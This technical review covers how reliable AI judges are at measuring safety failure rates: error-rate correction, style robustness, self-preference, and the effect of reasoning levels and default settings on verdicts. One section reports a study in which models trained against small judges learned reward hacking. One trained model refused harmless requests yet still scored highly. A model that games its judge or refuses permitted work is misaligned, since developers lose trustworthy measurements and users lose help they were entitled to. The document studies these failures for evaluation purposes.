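*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The researchers calculated intervals by bootstrap, repeating the calculation on thousands of resampled versions of the data. The FPR used in the correction is based on 3 errors in 94, which gives a Wilson interval of about 1% to 9%. A bootstrap can mislead when a judge has made no errors on the labelled set, because every resample then has an FPR of exactly zero.

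Labelling a random sample of the judge's flags is often more efficient. The measured rate times the share of flags that are right equals TPR × prevalence, so

prevalence = measured rate × share of flags that are right / TPR

If people check 100 of judge B's flags and confirm 62, the estimate is 0.0258 × 0.62 / 0.80, or 2.0%. Its 95% interval is roughly 1.6% to 2.4%, much narrower than before, because all the false alarms are among the flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies attack success rates by the share of flags that are right. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed, which requires dividing by the TPR.

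### Rechecking on new models

Error rates measured on one model's outputs may not apply to another's. Suppose judge B's FPR is 1% on the old model but 2% on a new one that gives longer warnings. If the true prevalence is still 2%, the measured rate rises to 3.56%, and correcting it with the old FPR gives 3.2%. The new model would look about 60% worse than the old one, even though both fail at the same rate.

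Fiedler shows how bad this can get. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in accuracy, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
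| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead of Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias but widened the interval to −64 to +53 points. With judges as good as A and B, the distortion would be far smaller.

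PPI++ (prediction-powered inference) starts from a random sample of the new model's outputs that people have labelled. It takes the human-labelled rate in that sample and adds a weight times the difference between the judge's rate on the full test set and the judge's rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. Fiedler found it the most reliable method overall, though it overestimated the difference in biology.

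Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays valid when the labelled set contains a different share of failures from the test set. PPI++ does not, so it could not use the labelled set of 100 failures and 300 acceptable outputs. Rogan–Gladen therefore suits cases where only the prevalence changes between models, since one enriched set can serve many of them. If the judge's error rates change, each model needs its own labels. For a rare failure, a practical compromise is to label about 100 flagged outputs from every new model, which reveals a change in false alarms, and to provoke some failures to check the TPR.

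Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J between models and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify using shared error rates. In maths, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still produced a confident and wrong lead for Qwen.

### What a good test score can miss

A judge can do well on labelled outputs and then fail on the same content in another style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 unsafe and 50 safe answers and had a language model rewrite them as bullet lists, news reports and stories. A human annotator confirmed that almost none of the correct labels had changed. The story versions had the largest effect:

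| Judge | TPR: original | TPR: story | FPR: original | FPR: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate (1 − TPR) rose by 0.24, or 12 more missed answers out of 50. With so few answers, the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Bullet lists barely affected any judge. The test set should therefore include the styles that the tested model uses, and a judge validated on short factual answers needs another check before use on role-play.

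Agreement with people doesn't predict this kind of robustness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared 11 judges from 2024 or before on 2,303 pairs of answers, each with three human annotations. The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B were among the better judges at agreeing with people, but the order of the answers shifted the win rates they gave by 16 and 18 points. Adding a made-up source to one model's answers lowered that model's win rate by up to 8 points, depending on the judge.

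Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested juries, which decide by majority vote. Their best jury, which combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, was much less sensitive to surface features than most single judges. Juries agreed with people about as well as the best single judges did. Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second answer and Llama 3 70B the first, so their position biases partly cancelled out. Apologies remained a problem, probably because nearly all the judges favoured them. A jury is therefore most useful when its members err in different directions, as Apollo's work on judges of coding agents also suggests.

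An evaluator can run a similar check without collecting many new labels. They copy the labelled outputs, changing only the tone or format, have a person confirm on a sample that the labels still hold, and compare the judge's TPR and FPR on the originals and the copies. This is worth doing for every finalist.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results, on answers to jailbreak attacks. Four open-weight models answered 100 harmful requests under five attack methods. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then ran four other safety judges on a balanced subset, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help. One judge, JailJudge, had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported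 success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the sample left out the obvious refusals and all the acceptable answers in it were hard cases. The FPRs would be much lower on a full set of outputs, so these figures don't show that safety judges in general are close to guessing. The four judges were also older specialised models, not current general ones. The study is better evidence that attack success rates can be badly inflated, because those rates count the answers that a judge has flagged.

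It also shows that on some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. On answers that three judges had all misjudged, the fourth did far worse than usual. Unanimous verdicts therefore need human spot checks too.

### Does it matter if a judge grades its own family?

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may choose its own answer on merit. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* addresses this by comparing how the judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same answer. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the judge's scores with reference judgments of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that on hard questions, a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it misses the error.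 The paper therefore measures how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had judges score models' selections instead of their writing, which removes most stylistic clues. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

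These results are consistent with each other if judges respond to signs of authorship, such as a label or a familiar style. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on outputs a judge recognised as its own. On a coding benchmark, the preference remained even among the outputs that were most predictable to the judge, so familiar wording doesn't fully explain it. Evaluators should hide model names because doing so is easy, but they shouldn't expect it to remove the bias from written answers.

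AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), a guide for practitioners, argues that the same model can usually do the main task and judge the results if the judging task is a narrow yes/no decision and its verdicts match human labels on a held-out test set. This is reasonable for a team that only compares versions of its own product, because constant leniency affects every version similarly. It is riskier when comparing developers, because leniency towards one developer changes the ranking.

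The direct way to check whether a judge is biased toward its own model family is to calculate its TPR and FPR separately for outputs from that family and from others. This takes many labels. Even with 100 failures from each group, the difference between a TPR of 0.80 on the judge's own family and 0.90 on the others would be only just distinguishable from chance. If a judge from outside the family performs equally well, choosing it is easier than proving that the family judge is fair.

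### Keeping the training judge out of the metric

Developers also use judges to train models, by rewarding outputs that the judge scores highly. The model may then learn to score higher without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. If the same judge supplies the evaluation metric, that metric improves too.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b. They used the small judges to train three other models, and scored those models with gpt-oss-120b as well. When the small judges didn't reason, most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from them, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. An evaluator who looked only at the small judges' scores would have missed the decline.

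An ordinary validation test, which measures agreement on stored outputs, doesn't show how a judge will perform once a model trains against it. On stored outputs, a 14B judge without reasoning had an alpha of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b, or 0.90 when it also received a written rubric for each prompt. An 8B judge with reasoning had an alpha of 0.89. Yet training with the 14B judge led to reward hacking with or without the rubrics, while models trained with the 8B judge kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

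Even those gains were not real improvements. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with a 4B reasoning judge and found that it refused harmless requests and still got high scores. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, also preferred the model's outputs to a baseline model's answers about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The two other models trained in the same way did less well on that benchmark.

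A separate metric judge is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It should preferably come from another developer, and it should have no role in giving rewards, filtering training data or selecting prompts, because each of these adapts the tested model to the judge's errors. People should also read a random sample of outputs after each round of training, including outputs the judge passed.

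## How does the reasoning level change a judge's verdicts?

Raising a judge's reasoning level corrects some of its verdicts and makes others wrong. Whether the judge improves overall depends on the model, the task and the threshold the evaluator uses. In safety studies, the effects range from a gain of 14.5 points on complicated policies to a loss of about two thirds of a classifier's recall at a strict threshold. Several of the most detailed comparisons come from other fields, such as grading maths proofs, and may not apply to safety.

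### Small gains can hide many changed verdicts

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared three small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The models read pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which answer in each pair is better, and had to pick the better one. For the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, the researchers also counted how often only one of the two modes was right:

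| Type of pair | Right only with reasoning | Right only without reasoning | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2.66% | 1.82% | 4.48% |
| Safety | 6.15% | 2.70% | 8.85% |
| Maths and code | 16.58% | 1.72% | 18.30% |
| Hard chat | 22.53% | 3.96% | 26.49% |

On the safety pairs, accuracy rose by 3.45 points, but 8.85% of the verdicts changed, and about three in ten of those changes were for the worse. Some verdicts would probably have changed between two identical runs as well, because the models' answers involve some randomness. The two modes also used slightly different sampling settings.

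Verdicts can change even when accuracy doesn't. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had judges pass or fail 200 solutions to Olympiad problems and compared their decisions with human grades. This is not a safety task. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human grades on 84.0% of solutions at both its default and high reasoning levels, though the high level cost four times as much. Ten decisions differed between the two levels, so five must have changed for the better and five for the worse. Grayzel ran Gemini only once per level, so these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The cheaper judges in the study, which Grayzel ran four times each, had standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points in their agreement with the human grades.

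Models show a similar pattern when they carry out tasks instead of judging. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), higher effort often raises an agent's total success rate, but the agent can still fail tasks that it solves at lower effort.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee an equal failure rate either. Here is an invented example with 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are real failures:

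| | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 160 | 190 |
| False alarms | 98 | 128 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 138 | 138 |
| Accuracy | 98.62% | 98.62% |
| Measured rate | 2.58% | 3.18% |

The high level catches 30 more failures but also raises 30 more false alarms, so it reports 60 more failures in total with the same accuracy. Switching to the high level between two test runs would therefore make the tested model look almost a quarter worse, and an evaluator who compared only the accuracies would miss this effect.

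### Complicated policies benefit more than simple ones

Reasoning improves a judge's verdicts most on maths and code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges on three benchmarks of answer pairs. Reasoning helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and the judges sometimes did worse with it.

In the individual cases the researchers read, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and it made the verdict worse when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the question.

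The safety results of Jayarao and colleagues fit this account. They also tried giving the judges a rubric instead of reasoning, with these accuracies on the safety pairs:

| Model size | Neither | Reasoning | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.8% | 48.1% | 44.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.5% |
| 4 billion | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |

The smallest model did no better than guessing in any mode. For the other two, the rubric helped far more than reasoning did. The rubric described what a good refusal contains, penalised hedged answers that still gave harmful content, and covered needless refusals of harmless requests. Without it, a model has to infer the evaluator's policy, and reasoning for longer adds no information about what that policy is.

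The main results don't include a judge with both a rubric and reasoning, which is the combination most evaluators would use. *SafePyramid* (2026) comes closer, because it tests how well GPT-5.5 applies written safety policies at low and xhigh reasoning. The higher level made little difference when the model could apply each rule separately. On the two harder groups of policies, it raised the score by 5.5 points where rules depend on one another and by 14.5 points where the policy framework is unfamiliar.

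Reasoning may also make a judge rely more on the written policy. In *LPG* (2026), reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of policy questions only slightly, from 75.6% to 77.3%. The researchers then deleted the rule that each unsafe output had broken, which made the output acceptable. The judge changed its verdict to safe in 82% of cases with reasoning and 64% without. Just reordering the rules lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without reasoning and hardly affected it with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, was more accurate on the original policies (81.7%) than Qwen3-4B with or without reasoning, but it changed its verdict in only 36% of cases after the deletion.

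An ordinary accuracy test would have shown a gain of less than two points and missed most of this benefit. An evaluator whose policy departs from common practice should therefore compare reasoning levels on cases where that policy changes the verdict. More reasoning may also help with checks that require many separate comparisons. The list-and-check prompt for omissions improved when Fox and colleagues raised its reasoning level and token limit together.

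Reasoning also reduced some of the biases in the 4-billion-parameter judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested. When they swapped the order of the answers, its safety verdicts were consistent in 93.4% of cases with reasoning and 88.9% without. When they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the figures were 93.7% and 90.3%. In a multilingual test, average accuracy on safety pairs rose from 78.6% to 83.0% with reasoning, and it improved in all 23 languages except Vietnamese.

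### Why reasoning can lower recall at a strict threshold

For a rare failure, the evaluator needs a very low false positive rate, and a more accurate judge isn't necessarily better at achieving one. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested open-weight models on spotting unsafe text and on spotting answers that their source documents don't support. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by as much as 11.1% for fine-tuned models, but it usually lowered recall when the false positive rate was capped at 1%.

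Their method relies on a confidence score, which they obtain from the probabilities that the model gives to its next token, a word or part of a word:

1. They give the model the text and begin its answer for it, stopping just before the label.
2. They read the probabilities of the next token being "Safe" or "Unsafe".
3. They divide the probability of "Unsafe" by the sum of the two, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
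4. At the default threshold, they count every text with a score above 0.5 as unsafe.
5. For the strict test, they raise the threshold until at most 1% of the safe texts are above it, then count how many unsafe texts remain above it.

With reasoning on, the model writes out its reasoning before step 2, and this changes the scores. The researchers interrupted the reasoning after every token to check the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The scores of other false positives also rose steadily, on average, during the reasoning. This is probably because once the model has written an argument for one label, the other label no longer fits the preceding text.

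Most scores therefore end up below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of texts that the judge gets wrong. Without reasoning, many more scores are between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong ones tend to be less extreme. An invented example with 100 failures and 100 acceptable outputs shows why this matters:

| Score | Failures, no reasoning | Acceptable, no reasoning | Failures, reasoning | Acceptable, reasoning |
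|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 5 | 0 | 75 | 10 |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 35 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 30 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.50 | 30 | 80 | 18 | 87 |

At a threshold of 0.5, reasoning raises accuracy from 75% to 84.5%. But if the evaluator can accept only one false alarm, the judge without reasoning can use a threshold of 0.80 and still catch 40 failures. With reasoning, even a threshold of 0.99 produces ten false alarms. The evaluator has to raise it further, into a group of outputs where failures and acceptable outputs have almost identical scores. If their order there is random, only about 14 failures will remain above the threshold on average.

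Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify safety and tested it on nine datasets. With reasoning, it had a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 15.3% at the default threshold. At an FPR of 1%, its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. At that FPR, if 2% of outputs were real failures, about 22% of its flags would be correct with reasoning and 45% without.

Fine-tuning seems to have caused much of this gap. It lowered recall at the strict threshold by 15.7% with reasoning and raised it by 8.2% without. If those are percentage points, the original model's recall was nearly the same with reasoning (about 29.5%) as without (about 31.8%). But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the researchers didn't fine-tune, also had lower recall with reasoning (16.8%) than without (30.6%). The evidence that reasoning lowers recall is therefore stronger than the evidence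 for how much it lowers it.

The harm depends on how many confident false alarms the judge produces. On CovidQA, a non-safety set of questions about Covid research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the judge wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the acceptable answers at the default threshold, so the researchers hardly needed to raise it.

Other work on guard classifiers also suggests that they gain little from reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes the same shift to extreme scores and the same loss of recall at a strict FPR. Adding reasoning to a given base model didn't improve its accuracy. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning, the verdict almost never changed, and they suspect that the text only justifies a verdict the model would have given anyway. The prompt whose score rose from 9% to 99% is a counterexample.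 Regenerating the reasoning would also leave the verdict unchanged if reasoning shifted it in the same direction every time.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label scored 77.31 at detecting harmful answers, while a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard scored 76.56. The reasoning guards were slightly ahead on several of the smaller test sets. These guards differ in more than their reasoning, so the comparison shows only that a guard can perform well without reasoning.

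Chegini and colleagues tried three ways around the problem:

- **Averaging:** They averaged the scores from the two modes. On the datasets for unsupported answers, this matched or beat the better mode, at the price of running the judge twice.
- **A certainty requirement:** They told the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one safety dataset, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at an FPR of 1% from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning, though the mode without reasoning remained better overall.
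- **Stated confidence:** They asked the judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Recall was then 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Both figures are poor, apparently because the stated numbers are too coarse for setting an exact threshold.

An evaluator who can't get token probabilities may have to use the judge's stated confidence, and in that case reasoning helps slightly. A judge that gives only a yes or no has no threshold to raise, so the evaluator has to accept the FPR that comes with each reasoning level and needs to measure it separately from accuracy.

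### Large judges often gain less

Apollo Research compared all 16 of its judges of coding agents with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, on the same sessions. High reasoning raised the small judges' rank correlation with the reference scores by 0.06 to 0.09. Without reasoning, the correlation was 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and these judges underrated failures more.

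Most of the large judges gained almost nothing from more reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8's rank correlation improved by only 0.012, although its average error fell by 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. GPT-5.5's error fell by 0.05 points, at an extra cost of $0.10 per session. Reasoning can't be switched off completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so their results may understate the effect. All these gains are measured against Apollo's model-written reference scores.

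Apollo suggests that the gains are small because of its output format. The judges have to write a detailed, structured rationale, and they typically commit to a score 60% to 80% of the way through their output. Even with built-in reasoning off, they do much of their reasoning in the visible answer. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running the same judges without the rationale. Longer rationales were not associated with better scores, which suggests that any benefit comes from the structure.

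*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a study outside safety, compares judges that explain their verdict first with judges that give only the verdict. Without the explanation, judges were generally less consistent on easy pairs of answers. On hard pairs, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or improved slightly. Turning reasoning off may therefore not be as harmless for a judge that outputs only "yes" or "no" as it was for Apollo's large judges.

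The starting level of reasoning matters as well as size. In Grayzel's proof-grading study, GPT-OSS-120B's raw agreement with the human grades rose from 0.72 at minimal effort, where it did almost no reasoning, to 0.84 at xhigh. The 0.72 was hardly better than the 0.715 that a judge would have scored on a similar sample by marking every proof as failing. Gemini 3.1 Pro already used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default level, and it gained nothing when that rose to about 10,400.

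Fine-tuned judges can also benefit from more reasoning. In a training study by Liu and colleagues, which wasn't about safety, judges with higher reasoning levels agreed more closely with gpt-oss-120b. The low-level judge also led to worse reward hacking than the medium-level one, but it was trained on about 125,000 examples instead of 165,000, so the reasoning level may not account for the whole difference.

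### More reasoning can improve one criterion and worsen another

The most complete comparison of reasoning levels concerns agents that operate a desktop computer, not safety. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol, from smallest to largest) judge every step of an agent's work at six reasoning levels. For each step, the judge identified the subgoal the agent was pursuing and assessed whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

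The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table gives Sol's results on two of the criteria, then each model's average over all four:

| Level | Sol: completion | Sol: feasibility | Sol: average | Terra: average | Luna: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 |
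| Low | 86.8 | 65.9 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 91.3 | 64.1 | 80.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| High | 93.3 | 65.8 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Xhigh | 93.8 | 65.3 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Max | 94.3 | 61.9 | 82.0 | 80.9 | 75.7 |

Terra did worse with low, medium or high reasoning than with none, and Luna did slightly worse at low. A low level is therefore not always a safe compromise between cost and quality. The researchers suggest that too small an allowance may cut the reasoning short, but they didn't test this.

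With more reasoning, Sol got much better at recognising completed subgoals but worse at judging feasibility. It labelled 9.7% of cases infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1% at max, while humans labelled 15.3% infeasible. A safety metric based on this share would have nearly halved, moving further from the human figure, even though the judge's average score improved. A rubric with several criteria therefore needs a separate comparison for each one.

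The name of a level also doesn't show how much a model reasons. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 chose between two options in dilemmas, which is a different task from judging outputs. The model never used its reasoning at the two lowest effort levels, and used it on only about a fifth of the prompts at the highest. The level had no detectable effect on its choices. If changing the level doesn't seem to affect a judge's verdicts, the evaluator should check the number of reasoning tokens before concluding that reasoning doesn't matter.

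### Choosing the model and level together

The best model can depend on the reasoning level. In Wang and colleagues' results, Terra scores 77.2 and Sol 74.8 with no reasoning, but Sol leads by 81.5 to 77.1 at high. An evaluator who chose a model with reasoning off and then tuned the level would have discarded Sol, the judge with the highest score. Raising the level can also be cheaper than switching to a bigger model. Terra at max slightly outperformed Sol at medium and cost 22% less.

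Apollo likewise recommends a reasoning level for each model, such as high for Gemini 3 Flash ($0.04 per session) and off for Sonnet 5 ($0.19 per session).

Each serious candidate is worth testing at least at its lowest reasoning level, its default and a high one. Where to start depends on the task. Reasoning off is the natural first choice for a guard classifier that has an adjustable threshold and looks for a rare failure. For a policy with many exceptions, starting with a high level and a generous token limit makes sense. A large general model that has to write a structured rationale may not need built-in reasoning.

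An evaluator can compare two reasoning levels by counting the verdicts that changed in each direction, separately for failures and acceptable outputs. Suppose that on 300 acceptable outputs, the high level wrongly flags nine that the low level passed, and passes two that the low level wrongly flagged. The FPR has risen by 2.3 percentage points, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evaluator needs more acceptable outputs before relying on the difference. Running each level twice shows how many verdicts change even when the level stays the same.

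Zhang and colleagues propose a different solution, a router, which is a small program that decides case by case whether the judge should reason. On data similar to its training data, the router matched the accuracy of a judge that always reasons, at roughly half the cost. This makes it attractive for live moderation. In a safety metric, however, the router becomes part of the judge configuration, because a change in the style of the tested model's outputs could change how many of them are judged with reasoning. The evaluator would then have to validate the router and both modes together.

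## Why should the reasoning level be fixed, and how is it done?

Evaluators should fix the reasoning level because changing it can move a failure rate even when the tested model stays the same. The argument has three premises:

1. Changing a judge's reasoning level can change its TPR and FPR.
2. The measured rate depends on the TPR and FPR as well as on the prevalence.
3. People who compare two measured rates want to know whether the tested models differ.

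Therefore, evaluators should keep the reasoning level the same in all runs that they plan to compare.

The first premise is empirical, and the earlier comparisons of reasoning levels support it more strongly for some judges than for others. The second premise follows from the formula for the measured rate. The third is true of most safety metrics, but not of a one-off audit.

Here is an invented judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01 at a low level, and 0.95 and 0.03 at a high level. It scores 10,000 outputs at each level, and the prevalence is 2% both times:

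| | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 180 | 190 |
| False alarms | 98 | 294 |
| Measured rate | 2.78% | 4.84% |

The measured rate rises by 74%, and false alarms make up about 95% of the increase. An evaluator who didn't know about the switch might correct the second rate with the error rates from the low level. The result would be (0.0484 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 4.3%, more than twice the true prevalence. Judging more outputs wouldn't reveal the mistake. The difference is already more than seven standard errors, so a significance test would confirm that the rate changed but not that the judge caused the change.

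The switch can also hide a real improvement. If developers had halved the true rate to 1% between the two runs, the metric would still have risen to 3.92%.

When the judge stays the same, the FPR cancels out of the comparison:

change in measured rate = (TPR − FPR) × change in prevalence

At the low reasoning level, TPR − FPR is 0.89, so the measured change is 89% of the real change and in the same direction. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same on both models' outputs, which the evaluator still has to check.

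### Leaving the setting out does not keep it constant

If a request doesn't specify a reasoning level, the provider applies the model's default, and providers change defaults between models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also covers older models, lists the default for GPT-5 as medium. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) lists the default for GPT-5.1 as none, meaning no reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with medium as the default again.

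The other two big vendors have lowered their defaults. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes a change from high to medium, and Anthropic's *Effort* describes the same change between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Here are the defaults for some of the models an evaluator might use as a judge:

| Model | Default level | Can users switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | medium | no, the lowest level is minimal |
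| GPT-5.1 | none | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | no, the lowest level is low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | high | not reliably, the lowest level is minimal |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | not reliably, the lowest level is minimal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | no, the lowest level is low |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | not reliably, the lowest level is minimal |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | yes, at high effort or below |
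| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | yes, at high effort or below |

An evaluator who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without setting a reasoning level switched from a judge that reasons to one that doesn't. This matters a lot for some metrics, such as one that counts omissions with Fox and colleagues' list-and-check prompt.

An explicit setting can stop working too, but the evaluator is more likely to notice. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support `none`, and trying to disable thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error. The evaluator then has to choose another level and can record the change. A request that omits the level still works when the default is different, so the evaluator gets no warning.

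All these changes came with new models, so an evaluator who stays on one snapshot and calls it directly through the API may well keep the same default. But software between the evaluator and the model can set its own default. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the tool in February 2026 with a default reasoning level of high. It lowered the default to medium on March 4 because long thinking made the interface appear frozen for some users, then restored high on April 7 after complaints. These changes did not affect the API.

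A judge that ran through Claude Code without an effort setting would therefore have used high effort in February, medium in March and high again in late April, all with the same model. Anthropic's tests had shown medium to be only slightly less capable on most tasks, but users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium.

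This is only indirect evidence about safety metrics, because it comes from complaints about a coding tool, Claude Code, rather than from measurements. A bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning also contributed to the complaints from March 26. Scoring the same stored outputs at the old and new defaults and comparing the failure rates would give direct evidence. Any evaluator can run this test on their own metric without new human labels.

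Some products don't let users choose the reasoning level. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, its tool for office tasks. An evaluator can't fix a judge's reasoning level in such an app, which is a good reason to run judges through an API.

### What a label such as "high" leaves open

The amount a model reasons can vary between requests even when its reasoning level is fixed. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company's system writes the effort level into the prompt, and the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* also describes thinking levels as relative guidelines.

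The same label can also mean different things in different models. OpenAI asked GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, both set to medium, for a command that lists installed software packages. GPT-5 used about 250 tokens and GPT-5.1 about 50. OpenAI chose this easy question to advertise GPT-5.1's speed, so the gap is probably smaller on hard questions, where OpenAI claims GPT-5.1 remains persistent.

Anthropic's models differ in the same way. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the model tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, especially at xhigh and max. An evaluator who upgrades without setting a level gets a lower default level, but the new model tends to think more at that level, so the evaluator has to count tokens to tell whether the judge reasons more or less overall. Anthropic also calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet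 5. Copying "high" from an old judge to a new one therefore doesn't keep the amount of reasoning constant.

The amount of reasoning varies by item, even within one model. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At medium effort it may skip thinking, at high it almost always thinks, and at xhigh and max it always does. In a safety metric, the simple items are probably plain refusals, while borderline answers get more thought. The judge could therefore reason more often when the tested model refuses less often.

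Suppose a judge's FPR is 0.01 when it skips reasoning and 0.03 when it reasons. It reasons on 40% of the old model's acceptable outputs and 70% of the new model's, so its overall FPR is 0.018 on the old model and 0.024 on the new one. If 2% of each model's outputs are failures, the measured failure rate rises by about 0.6 percentage points, even though the evaluator kept the judge's reasoning level at medium throughout.

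A level at which the judge always reasons, or never does, would avoid this problem, though the length of any reasoning would still vary. But documentation is not a reliable guide to what a judge does. In the dilemma test described earlier, Claude Opus 5 mostly skipped its reasoning even at its highest effort level. Google warns that its minimal level doesn't guarantee that thinking is off.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much a judge reasons. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking and "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. Adding "consider each criterion carefully" to a rubric may therefore increase the judge's reasoning without changing the effort setting.

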